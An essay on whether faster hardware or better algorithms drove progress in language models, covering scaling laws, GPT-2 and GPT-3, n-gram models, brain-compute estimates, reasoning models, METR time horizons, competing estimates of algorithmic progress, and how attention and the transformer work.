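Kaplan and colleagues found that the shape of a transformer made little difference to its loss. They kept the number of weights fixed and varied the number of layers, their width and other proportions. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

By the paper's compute formula, reducing loss by 3% takes about 1.8 times as much compute. That would matter to an engineer with a large budget, but it is small compared with the range of compute the paper covers.

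This finding is good evidence that nobody needed to find exactly the right number of layers. People sometimes cite it as proof that design hardly matters once there is enough compute, but the experiment mostly compared transformers with other transformers, so it provides almost no evidence about what would have happened if nobody had invented the transformer. Kaplan and colleagues did train some LSTMs for comparison, and these did worse than the transformers on tokens late in a passage.

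"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" acknowledged that it had no theory of why its laws held. It estimated that they would fail at around 10^24 FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, because beyond that point the formula for compute predicted a lower loss than the formula for data allowed. This contradiction arose because the paper recommended adding text only slowly as compute grew.

### From GPT-2 to GPT-3

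OpenAI's GPT series comes closest to a pure scaling experiment on a working product. According to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), GPT-3 has the same design as GPT-2 (2019), except that some layers can use a different set of earlier tokens.

| | GPT-2 | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1.5 billion | 175 billion |
| Training text | 40 gigabytes | 570 gigabytes |

GPT-3's training compute follows from its size and its 300 billion training tokens. GPT-2's is less certain because it depends on how many passes OpenAI made through the training data. GPT-2's 40 gigabytes of training text come to about 9.5 billion tokens, so one pass would have taken about 9 × 10^19 FLOP. Even if OpenAI made twenty passes, GPT-3 used about 180 times as much compute as GPT-2.

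GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples in its input, without any change to its weights. A user could show it three English words with their French translations, add a fourth English word, and get the French. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) describes this ability as mostly absent from GPT-2, and reports that average accuracy on 42 benchmarks rose with model size. On the trivia questions of TriviaQA, GPT-3 got 64.3% right with no examples and 71.2% with several. OpenAI reported in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) that the second score equaled the best of any system that answered from memory, including systems trained specially for the task. On some other benchmarks, the specially trained systems were still ahead.

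*Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) records a discussion among researchers who found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from a bigger model and more data. The scaling laws had given them no reason to expect this, since those laws predict the loss, and Kaplan and colleagues had warned that smooth improvement in the loss could hide what look like sudden changes in ability.

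This supports the sufficient reading over a short period, because the methods of 2019 produced the results of 2020 when given much more hardware and fourteen times as much text. It also supports the necessary reading far better than chess or image recognition did. Blue Gene/L, the supercomputer of 2005, would have needed 38 years at full speed to train GPT-3. Methods a hundred times as efficient would have cut that to less than five months, but even with those methods the machine of 1997 would have needed a century.

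### Counting words instead

The sufficient reading looks much weaker when the known methods are those of the 1990s. Speech recognizers of that period relied on n-gram models, which predict the next word by counting. To continue "the cat sat on the", a 5-gram model finds every place in its training text where "cat sat on the" occurs and counts the words that came next. If those four words never occur together, it uses the last three.

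In 2007, Thorsten Brants and colleagues at Google described n-gram models built from as many as two trillion tokens, nearly seven times as many as GPT-3 was later trained on. Their paper, *Large Language Models in Machine Translation*, showed that the models were useful as one component of a translation system. *Infini-gram* (2024) modernized the method, using a trillion tokens and removing the limit on sequence length so that the program can use the longest match it finds. Its counts can improve a neural language model's predictions. But neither system had abilities comparable to GPT-3's.

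GPT-3's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10^23 possible sequences of five tokens. Most are nonsense, but the sensible ones still vastly outnumber those that anyone has written down. Counting how often one sequence appears also doesn't help with a similar one. Even if "the cat sat on the mat" appears many times in the text, a model that only counts learns nothing from it about kittens and rugs. A neural network can represent "cat" and "kitten" by similar numbers, so whatever it learns about one largely carries over to the other.

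An n-gram model can't use much compute either. Counting takes a few operations per token, whereas training GPT-3 took about a trillion FLOP per token. Once the program has counted all the text, a faster computer can't improve the model. No amount of hardware would have made this method match GPT-3, so the compute-equivalent gain from replacing it has no finite value.

A defender of Moravec could fairly answer that n-grams were the wrong old method to scale. Researchers in 2007 also had neural networks, including the LSTM, which do improve with size. Even so, Google had the text and an enormous number of computers, and its engineers used them to count n-grams.

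### The brain's lifetime of computing

Moravec estimated that matching the brain would take 10^14 instructions a second. At that rate, thirty years of life come to about 10^23 instructions. Kurzweil's estimate and Bostrom's upper bound give larger totals.

| | Total operations |
|---|---|
| Thirty years at Moravec's rate | 1 × 10^23 |
| Training GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10^23 |
| Thirty years at Kurzweil's rate | 2 × 10^25 |
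| Thirty years at Bostrom's upper bound | 1 × 10^26 |
| Training the largest models of 2026 | about 3 × 10^27 |

*Trends in AI*, which the research organization Epoch AI updated in November 2026, reports that training compute for the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in all. Most of the growth came from higher spending, not from cheaper chips. If GPT-3 was close to the trend in 2020, we can extrapolate that the largest models now take around 3 × 10^27 FLOP to train.

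GPT-3's training used about three times Moravec's total of 10^23 operations for thirty years of a human life. The model wrote fluently but scored 43.9% on MMLU, where guessing would score 25% and experts about 90%. At least with the methods of 2020, 10^23 operations were not enough to produce a human-level mind.

Moravec's figure, however, was for running a mind, whereas training is a way of finding the software. GPT-3 uses about 350 billion FLOP to produce one token. At the speed of ordinary speech, or about 3.5 tokens a second, it would use 1.2 × 10^12 FLOP a second, little more than a hundredth of Moravec's rate. Training it took more computation than a brain would perform in thirty years at that rate, but the thirty-year total leaves out the evolution that shaped the brain a child starts with.

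Instructions aren't FLOP, either, since many only move or compare numbers. The conversion could easily be off severalfold, though this matters less than the thousandfold gap between Moravec's estimate and Bostrom's upper bound.

AI systems came to match skilled people at many kinds of office and technical work somewhere between 10^23 and 10^27 FLOP of training compute. That range is too wide to confirm any particular estimate of the brain's computing power.

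### Reasoning models

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models. A reasoning model writes out its working, often at great length, before it answers. Developers make one by training a pretrained model further with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, and a program checks each answer, for example by comparing it with a known solution or by running the model's code. The training then makes successful attempts more likely and failed ones less likely.

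As with self-play in Go, compute can produce new training material wherever a computer can check the answer, without anyone writing more text. It also opens a further use for hardware after training, since a model can work longer on a hard problem or try it repeatedly. Each extra token takes about two FLOP per weight.

Reinforcement learning is much older than language models, but it can reward only what a model sometimes gets right. A model can learn from a problem it solves once in a thousand attempts, but not from one it never solves. Large-scale pretraining probably had to come first, because smaller models would have failed too often to learn this way. If so, more compute made an old method usable, much as it did for backpropagation.

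### What models could do by late 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates how long a human expert needs for each task and fits a curve relating that time to the model's chance of success. The time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. It was about two seconds for GPT-2, nine seconds for GPT-3 and about four minutes for GPT-4, which was released in 2023.

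In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. The tasks are mostly in software and have checkable answers.

The rate at which AI time horizons double is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, while a plausible systematic error would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30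 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

A bigger objection is that office work is messier than a test. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI. For tasks that the models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This is a strong reason not to equate 27 hours with three days of any employee's job. It is weaker evidence against rapid progress, since horizons that are too long by a constant factor can still double at the same rate. But Naam says the gap has been growing, which would make the real rate slower too.

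The results in mathematics are harder to dispute. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about how closely computers can approximate the best solutions to hard problems. The release included a version for Lean, a program that checks proofs. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November. In December an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology, with a Lean proof of the main result (GeekRadar 2026, *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*).

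Models do worse where nobody can easily check the answer. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results would be expected if much of the recent progress came from reinforcement learning, which needs a reliable way to tell success from failure.

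### Scale or new training stages

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single capability index. Since the first reasoning models appeared, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. If the slower rate is what bigger pretraining and gradual refinements would have achieved on their own, these account for about two-fifths of the recent pace, and the rest came with reasoning.

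The training compute of leading models has grown at a steady rate of about fivefold a year since 2020, so its growth alone can't explain why capabilities began to improve more than twice as fast in 2024. The new training stage must have added something that more pretraining did not. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also dates the acceleration to the arrival of reasoning models, and cautions that it may not extend to tasks whose results are hard to verify.

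Better methods don't account for all of this progress, because reasoning models also use far more compute when they answer, which figures for training compute leave out. In addition, reinforcement learning started with a small share of compute, so developers could expand it much faster than their total compute grew. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, treats this as a temporary boost. It predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute and could no longer grow faster than the total. METR's November figures show no sign of the slowdown yet, since a doubling time of 3.6 months is still a tenfold increase every year.

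## Language models: what better methods achieved

Training a language model to a given level of performance takes far less compute than it used to. How strongly this counts against the hardware-bottleneck thesis depends on whether the saving also exists in small training runs. If the methods of 2023 needed only a tiny fraction of the compute that the methods of 2014 did, even in small runs, researchers with better ideas could have had the same results years earlier on slower machines. But the saving may exist only in very large runs, in which case nobody with a small computer could have benefited much from the better methods, or perhaps even noticed that they were better.

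### The 22,000-fold estimate

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, produced the best-known estimate of how much computation better methods save. They collected results for more than 400 language models from 2012 to 2023 and used the 231 for which they had the model's loss on a standard sample of text, its size, the amount of its training text and its publication date.

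They didn't retrain the old models. They took Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law and let both of its inputs, model size (N) and training text (D), become more effective every year:

effective size = N × e^(a × years)

effective text = D × e^(b × years)

If text became twice as effective each year, a model trained on a billion tokens in 2020 would do as well as one of the same effective size trained on four billion in 2018. Compute is proportional to model size times the number of training tokens (N × D), so the annual rates of improvement for the two add up to a single rate for compute. Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the formula and compared how well each predicted the performance of models left out of the fitting.

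In their preferred version, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. They extrapolated this rate from 2014 to 2023 and got a reduction of about 22,000-fold. Actual training compute grew about a million-fold in those years. Multiplied together, the two factors give 22 billion. On a logarithmic scale, where the factors add and can be divided into shares, the growth in compute contributed 58% of the total.

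The 22,000-fold estimate is very uncertain. Nine years of halving every 8.4 months would give a gain of only about 7,400-fold, and the ends of the confidence interval for the halving time would give about 190-fold and 17 million-fold. Ho and colleagues called the extrapolation naive because they had not observed a gain as large as 10,000-fold in their data. They also couldn't separate better algorithms from better training text, because either one lets a model reach the same loss with fewer tokens.

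### Whitfill's objection

As in chess, compute grew as methods improved, which makes it hard to separate their effects. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, also pointed out that the formula wrongly assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods in a given year. Some have better methods than others, and laboratories choose how much compute and text to use after learning from small experiments how good their methods are.

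This could bias the estimate in either direction. If the laboratories with the most text also have the best methods, the formula attributes some of the methods' effect to the text, and progress in methods looks too slow. But laboratories with excellent methods may need less text, while weaker ones use more to keep up. Extra text then appears to help little, and the formula attributes its effect to the passage of time, so progress in methods looks too fast. In Whitfill's simulations, a true improvement of 45% a year could look like 16.5% or 93%.

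He had some evidence that the second bias is the real one. Researchers can measure the exponent on training text by holding methods fixed and varying the amount of text. Hoffmann and colleagues published a value of 0.28, and Whitfill puts the experimental value at about 0.37, whereas Ho and colleagues' data gave about 0.04. The estimated rate of progress is the yearly improvement divided by this exponent, so an exponent that is nine times too small inflates the estimate ninefold.

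Applying that correction in full lengthens the halving time from eight months to about six years and reduces the factor of 22,000 to about 3. Whitfill called the factor of nine a first-pass estimate and said the studies could differ for many other reasons. The factor of nine is surely too large, because in direct experiments the transformer and later refinements alone cut the compute needed by more than a factor of 3. But the objection is sound, and Whitfill suggested running experiments to address it.

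### Removing one improvement at a time

Experiments avoid the bias because the experimenters choose the compute themselves. Gundlach and colleagues began with a transformer of 3.6 million weights and replaced one modern component at a time with an older one. They measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Modern component | Compute saved |
|---|---|
| A newer way to keep the numbers inside the network in a stable range | 1.87-fold |
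| A training rule that adapts the step size for each weight | 1.67-fold |
| A newer way to represent the order of the tokens | 1.44-fold |
| A newer type of neuron | 1.17-fold |
| A newer schedule for shrinking the steps during training | Less than 1.05-fold |

The combined saving is smaller than the product of these separate savings. Multiplying them, including the one from replacing the LSTM with an early transformer, predicts that the modern transformer should need 21.7 times less compute than an LSTM, but the actual factor was 7.9. For the changes since the first transformer alone, the predicted factor is 3.55 and the actual factor was 1.33. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Ford Model T engine in a modern car, where it might perform far worse than it did in the Model T. The modern components suit one another, so removing any one of them hurts performance more than it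 would in an older design.

They also included generous estimates from other research for three improvements they had not tested: 2-fold for mixture of experts (which uses only some of the model's weights for each token), 3-fold for better training text and 1.6-fold for better ways of dividing text into tokens. The combined gain was about 76-fold, roughly 1/290 of Ho and colleagues' figure.

### Savings that grow with scale

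To find the rest, Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes. The best results for each design followed a power law in compute (C, in FLOP), where 1.9 is the loss that no model could remove:

transformer: loss = 1.9 + 86.2 / C^0.093

LSTM: loss = 1.9 + 39.7 / C^0.067

Ten times as much compute reduces the transformer's avoidable loss by 19% but the LSTM's by only 14%. The transformer's advantage therefore grows as the loss falls. The LSTM needs 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. By these formulas, that ratio grows about 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute.

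Most other design changes showed no such effect. Early and modern transformers improved with compute at nearly the same rate, and so did transformers trained with the old and new rules. Hestness and colleagues likewise found that the exponent did not change.

The second scale-dependent gain was the Chinchilla correction of 2022, in which Hoffmann and colleagues revised the balance between model size and training text that Kaplan and colleagues had recommended. According to a formula derived by Gundlach and colleagues, the correction reduces the compute needed by a factor of only about 1.2 at 10^20 FLOP, but by 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 and about 18 at 10^24. The earlier balance therefore wasted very little compute at the scale where people first used it.

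Gundlach and colleagues extended all these trends to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model's training budget in 2023.

| Change | Compute saved at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the transformer | 352-fold |
| From Kaplan's balance of size and text to Chinchilla's | 3.7-fold |
| Mixture of experts and smaller changes | 2.6-fold |
| All together | about 3,360-fold |

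On a logarithmic scale, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total. The gap between 3,360 and 22,000 is a factor of 6.5, which better text or untested innovations could explain. At 10^16 FLOP, the same changes give only about a 20-fold saving. Moore's law would have given a 32-fold improvement in ten years, so for people with small computers, hardware may have improved faster than methods.

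This is the best evidence available, but it relies on a very large extrapolation. The largest model had 29 million weights, about one six-thousandth as many as GPT-3, and the fits cover compute up to roughly 10^17 or 10^18 FLOP, so the 2023 figure lies four or five orders of magnitude beyond them. When Gundlach and colleagues kept the curves fixed to the measured results at 10^16 FLOP and changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they changed the exponent and left the rest of the formula alone, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million.

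The comparison may also have favored the transformer. Engineers have spent years learning how to scale transformers, and better settings might make a large LSTM improve faster. But the models processed only 128 tokens at a time, which may have understated the transformer's advantage, since it is largest late in long passages.

Forethought's August 2026 article *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* suggests the scale-dependent share may be even larger. It cites two studies in which the saving from mixture of experts grows with compute, reaching 7-fold at 10^22 FLOP in one and 20-fold at 10^20 FLOP in the other. Gundlach and colleagues had assumed a constant factor of 2.

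### Progress that depends on the comparison

When gains depend on scale, "the rate of algorithmic progress" is ambiguous because it varies with the model used for comparison. Suppose a laboratory trains the same mixture-of-experts transformer every year, changing only its size, and its compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the historical trend that Gundlach and colleagues use. They calculate that the model's advantage over an LSTM then grows by 63% a year. Its advantage over a dense transformer, which uses all its weights for every token, remains twofold.

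| Year | Compute | Saving over an LSTM (starting at 1,000) | Saving over a dense transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 2 |
| 1 | 4.1 | 1,630 | 2 |
| 2 | 17 | 2,660 | 2 |
| 3 | 69 | 4,330 | 2 |
| 4 | 283 | 7,060 | 2 |

If a laboratory has had no new ideas in four years, someone who uses the LSTM as the reference will still report rapid progress in its algorithms, while someone who uses the dense transformer will report none. Both measurements would be correct. Ho and colleagues' formula is vulnerable to this problem because it attributes steady improvement to the passage of time, and compute was also rising steadily over time.

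The same effect makes it impossible to give compute and methods fixed shares of the credit. The next table shows how much compute an LSTM would need to match each combination, in multiples of 10^16 FLOP, based on Gundlach and colleagues' estimates.

| | 10^16 FLOP | 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| **LSTM** | 1 | 1.3 million |
| **Modern methods** | 20 | 4.4 billion |

If we add the compute first, it contributes a factor of 1.3 million, or 63% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale, and the methods then contribute a factor of 3,360. If we improve the methods first, they contribute a factor of only 20, and the extra compute contributes the remaining factor of 220 million, or 87%. The machines and methods are the same in both calculations, but the shares differ because a factor of 168 appears only when the new methods run with the larger compute budget, an interaction like the one in the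 SAT-solving experiment.

Statisticians often divide credit between inputs using Shapley values, which average each input's contribution over every possible order of adding them. Ho and colleagues used this method and attributed 60 to 95% of the improvement in language models to compute scaling. Averaging divides the credit fairly, but it doesn't show how much models would have improved if either compute or methods had stayed the same.

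The shares credited to compute and to better methods also depend on which models one compares. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analyzed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They attribute 80 to 90% of the highest-scoring models' performance to compute, which grew about 5,000-fold while methods shared across the industry improved 7.5-fold. But the compute needed to reach a fixed, modest score on a test of knowledge and reasoning fell 50-fold among the major developers, and nearly 8,000-fold when smaller developers are included.

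The 5,000-fold figure for compute growth exaggerates how fast the leading models grew, because the comparison starts from Meta's Llama 2 70B, although OpenAI had already released the more capable GPT-4. At the usual fivefold a year, compute would have grown about 25-fold in two years. With a 7.5-fold improvement in methods, compute would then account for about 61% of the combined growth in logarithms, instead of 81%.

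### How fast methods are improving now

Estimates of the current rate differ more than fortyfold, partly because they measure different things. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates how quickly better methods make models cheaper to run, rather than to train. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks at how quickly developers match a result that others first achieved with more compute. Gundlach (2026), in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, used a public contest in which entrants train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed loss as fast as possible.

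In a February 2026 newsletter for Epoch AI, Anson Ho, the first author of the 2024 paper, gave a new best guess that the training compute needed for a given capability was falling about tenfold a year. He put an 80% chance on the true rate being between twofold and fiftyfold. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued the same month that improvements to the learning algorithm itself had been slow (Byrnes (2026), *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*).

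| Source | Improvement per year | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | About 1.3-fold | Learning algorithms since 2018, apart from the transformer and Chinchilla |
| Gundlach | 1.6-fold, or 2.2-fold with better data | Training a small GPT-2 |
| Ho and colleagues | About 3-fold | Pretraining, 2012 to 2023 |
| *The Price of Progress* | About 3-fold | Running a model |
| Epoch AI (Ho's guess) | 10-fold | All training, including the stages after pretraining |
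| MIRI | 16-fold to 60-fold | Catching up with earlier models, 2023 to 2025 |

Ho called the evidence for his number "pretty shoddy" and Whitfill's criticism of his earlier paper potentially devastating. His most concrete example was gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI that used about as much training compute as GPT-3 and did far better on the MMLU exam questions. He worked out a rate of two- to fivefold a year from such comparisons. He also noted that a rate of tenfold a year would mean DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model of late 2024, was about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, although the two designs don't look that different.

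He thought better data and scale-dependent gains explained much of this. One technique is distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities and needed 3% of the compute. But that 3% excludes the compute used to train the teacher. Because distillation needs a teacher that already has the ability, these savings are no evidence that a smaller computer could have produced it in the first place. Patel and Han (2026), in *pretraining progress is mostly data*, also attribute more of the saving at small scale to data than to model design.

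Byrnes admits that he has never trained a language model, but his breakdown is useful. He estimates that, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, better learning algorithms have reduced the compute needed by less than tenfold in total since 2018. He allows up to 3-fold for mixture of experts, less than 1.5-fold for the small changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested, and another 2-fold for tricks they left out. Innovations that let a model handle long passages add to this total, but he can't say by how much. He also excludes better data and new kinds of training, such as those behind reasoning models, which add abilities instead of saving compute.

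Another category is engineering that gets more out of the chips. Byrnes thinks people count some of this twice. Suppose a company runs its chips at 60% of their top speed, then buys many more, and the larger cluster runs at only 40%. Its engineers then get it back to 60%. They may report a 1.5-fold improvement in methods, but anyone who counted the new chips at 60% has already included that gain. Byrnes suspects that such double counting explains part of a claim by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that methods improve about fourfold a year, which would come to 16,000-fold over seven years.

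Ho and Byrnes differ more in their estimates than in their views. Ho's estimate includes gains from data and later training stages, and he agrees that a handful of ideas may account for much of the measured gain. They disagree about how much remains once those ideas and the data are excluded, and this can't be settled with public data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tried to measure the rate of improvement directly, but it had too few models of widely different sizes to test whether the gains depend on scale.

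### What it costs to match GPT-2

Byrnes checked his estimates against nanochat, Andrej Karpathy's small open-source system for training language models. Karpathy, who also reran the 1989 digit network, reported in January 2026 that a model trained with nanochat for three hours on eight graphics processors could beat GPT-2's overall score on 22 tests of knowledge and reasoning. Willison (2026) quotes him as saying that this training cost about $73, roughly 600 times less than the approximately $43,000 OpenAI spent to train GPT-2 in 2019.

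*Beating GPT-2 for <<$100*, Karpathy's account of the project, credits better hardware, software, algorithms and data without dividing the credit. Byrnes suggested this division:

| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
| Better use of the chips | 2.5 |
| Better training text | 8 |
| All together | 600 |

Only the first factor rests on a measured trend, a 30% yearly rise in FLOP per dollar. Byrnes chose the others to be plausible and to multiply to 600, so his view fits the total, but other divisions would too. Gundlach divided up the cost reduction for an earlier replication of GPT-2, which cost Karpathy $672 in 2024. He attributed about 10-fold to cheaper hardware, 3-fold to needing fewer FLOP and a little over 2-fold to better use of the chips. On a logarithmic scale, hardware accounts for about half of the reduction in his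 version and 28% in Byrnes's. Gundlach warns that some of his inputs could be wrong by a factor of four.

Even so, Byrnes's division allows a rough comparison of better chips with better methods and text. Using 2019 methods and text on 2026 chips would have cost about $7,000, while using 2026 methods and text on 2019 chips would have cost about $430. The second figure is probably too low, because some of the engineering suits only newer chips.

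If OpenAI made between ten and twenty passes through its text, training GPT-2 took about 1 to 2 × 10^21 FLOP. Better algorithms and text would cut that by a factor of 40 (5 × 8), to between 2 and 5 × 10^19 FLOP. At full speed, Blue Gene/L could have done this in one or two days in 2005, and the supercomputer of 1997 would have taken roughly nine to seventeen months. The real times would have been several times longer, as with AlexNet. Much of the reduction also depends on the filtered educational web pages used to train nanochat, which didn't exist then.

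### Whether cheaper training counts against the thesis

The necessary reading depends mainly on how much the newer methods would have helped on a small machine. A 300-MIPS workstation of 1997 could perform about 10^16 FLOP in a year. If the 22,000-fold gain applied at every scale, a year on that workstation with the methods of 2023 would have matched seven years on the 1997 supercomputer with the old ones. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, it would have matched little more than two days of the supercomputer's time.

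Their formulas also predict that after 10^16 FLOP of training, the transformer's loss is about 4.7 and the LSTM's about 5.3, which means they give the right token a typical probability of 0.9% and 0.5%. Neither model could write a sensible paragraph. On this account, someone who had the complete design of a modern transformer in 1997 would still have needed a much bigger computer. The necessary reading therefore holds for anything like GPT-3. For GPT-2, it holds if the hardware available was a 1990s workstation, but not if it was one of the largest supercomputers of 2005.

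However, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that because researchers were scaling up compute, they may have developed algorithms that work best at large scale. If their machines had stayed the same, they might have found methods that made much better use of small training runs. The 20-fold gain at 10^16 FLOP would then be a poor guide to what was possible on a small computer, and McCarthy's belief that the machines of his day were good enough would remain untested.

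The sufficient reading is more plausible here than it was for n-grams. On the fitted line, an LSTM would need about 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP to match a transformer trained with 1.3 × 10^22. Training budgets that grow fivefold a year would close that gap in about five years. A laboratory with a fixed budget would need about 31 years if a dollar bought 30% more FLOP each year. Neither estimate includes the difficulty of spreading an LSTM's step-by-step work over many chips. More hardware might therefore have been enough to reach any particular level of performance, but at a very high price and after a long delay.

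The evidence best supports Moravec's weaker claim, that faster machines help people find the software. If a method's advantage grows with compute, the method also becomes easier to recognize as compute increases. Forethought argues that even a badly built transformer would obviously beat an LSTM at 2026 scale, since it might still be 100 times as efficient, rather than 1,000 times. The Chinchilla correction fits this pattern. It was worth almost nothing at 10^20 FLOP, and researchers made it within two years of GPT-3, when it was worth perhaps a tenfold gain. Byrnes draws a similar lesson from the small number of large improvements since 2018. He thinks people working on a given kind of system soon come close to the best their hardware and data allow. He makes an exception for discoveries that change the kind of system, and the transformer may have been one.

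Whether hardware was the binding constraint depends on how fast methods improve, which is disputed. If compute grows fivefold a year, methods contribute 59% of the combined growth in logarithms if they improve tenfold a year, 41% at threefold and only 14% at Byrnes's 1.3-fold. These shares don't measure what an extra dollar would buy, but the fact that some gains depend on scale gives a hint. For a company already training the largest models, more compute was probably the better purchase, because it also increased the value of the transformer and of the Chinchilla correction. A laboratory that couldn't raise its budget had to rely on chips getting cheaper, at 30% a year. Methods improved about twice as fast as that even in the small-model contest, so better methods and better text were worth more to such a laboratory than waiting for the hardware.

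## The transformer: whether new hardware produced the idea

Moravec's claim that software follows hardware needs an example of an idea that people found because their machines had improved. The transformer is the obvious candidate, since today's language models depend on it and its designers at Google wanted a network that their chips could train quickly. But half of the design came from work on a machine translation problem that had little to do with chips.

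### Attention before the transformer

Researchers tried neural translation in the 1990s and gave it up. *On the Integration of Linguistic Features into Statistical and Neural Machine Translation* (2020) attributes this to a shortage of translated text and computers that were too weak. By 2014 the usual neural system had two recurrent networks, often LSTMs. The first read a sentence one word at a time and updated a list of numbers, its state, after each word. The second generated the translation from the final state. According to *Exploring Benefits of Transfer Learning in Neural Machine Translation* (2020), the system had to fit every sentence, however long, into 300 to 1,000 numbers before it produced the first word of the translation.

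In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) described a system that kept a separate list of numbers for every word of the original sentence. Before writing each new word, the system scored each list for relevance, turned the scores into weights that add up to 1, and took the weighted average of the lists. They called this attention. To translate "the" in "the man" into French, for example, the system could give some weight to "man", which determines whether the article should be *le*, *la*, *les* or *l'*.

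Researchers score translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. Attention raised the score from 17.8 to 26.8 after about five days of training. Moses, a conventional system built on phrase statistics, still scored 33.3, but the gap nearly closed on sentences that contained only words in the network's vocabulary.

Attention was therefore a remedy for forgetting. It did nothing to make training faster, because the recurrent networks were still there.

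### How a transformer works

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, kept the attention and removed the recurrence. Uszkoreit (2017), in *Transformer*, a post for Google's research blog, illustrates the design with the sentence "I arrived at the bank after crossing the river". To work out what "bank" means, the network proceeds as follows:

1. It represents each word by 512 numbers and adds a pattern of numbers that depends on the word's position. Without this pattern, it would have no information about word order.
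2. It multiplies each word's numbers by three learned tables, which gives the word a query, a key and a value of 64 numbers each.
3. It compares the query of "bank" with the key of every word by multiplying them number by number and adding up the results. It divides each total by 8, the square root of 64, to keep the scores from growing too large.
4. It turns the scores into weights. If "river" scored 3, "crossing" 1 and "arrived" 0, and there were no other words, the weights would be about 84%, 11% and 4%.
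5. It averages the values of all the words using these weights. The result becomes part of a new representation of "bank", which now contains a good deal of information about the river.

In symbols, with the queries, keys and values of all the words stacked into tables Q, K and V:

attention = softmax(Q × Kᵀ / √d) × V

Here d is the length of a key, and softmax turns scores into weights. The network does this calculation eight times in parallel with different learned tables, so that one set of weights can reflect grammar while another reflects meaning. A small ordinary network then processes each word separately. The 2017 design repeats these steps in six layers for reading and six for writing.

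A language model must predict each token from only the earlier ones. During training the full text is already available, so a transformer can make all its predictions at once if the program blocks the attention scores that would let a token draw on later ones. When the model generates text, it still has to produce one token at a time.

### Why an LSTM leaves chips idle

An LSTM cannot calculate its state after the tenth word until it has the state after the ninth. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) points out that backpropagation must also go one step at a time, in reverse order. A graphics processor can do thousands of multiplications at once, but the LSTM has to do its steps in order. Engineers can keep the chip busier by training on many sentences together, but with long sentences the chip runs out of memory.

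A transformer avoids the queue at the price of comparing every pair of words. Vaswani and colleagues give the amount of work in one layer as n² × d for attention and n × d² for a recurrent network, where n is the number of tokens and d now stands for the 512 numbers per word. Ignoring constant factors, this gives:

| | 50 tokens | 5,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Attention: operations | 1.3 million | 12.8 billion |
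| Recurrent: operations | 13 million | 1.3 billion |
| Attention: steps that must wait for one another | A fixed number | The same number |
| Recurrent: steps that must wait for one another | 50 | 5,000 |

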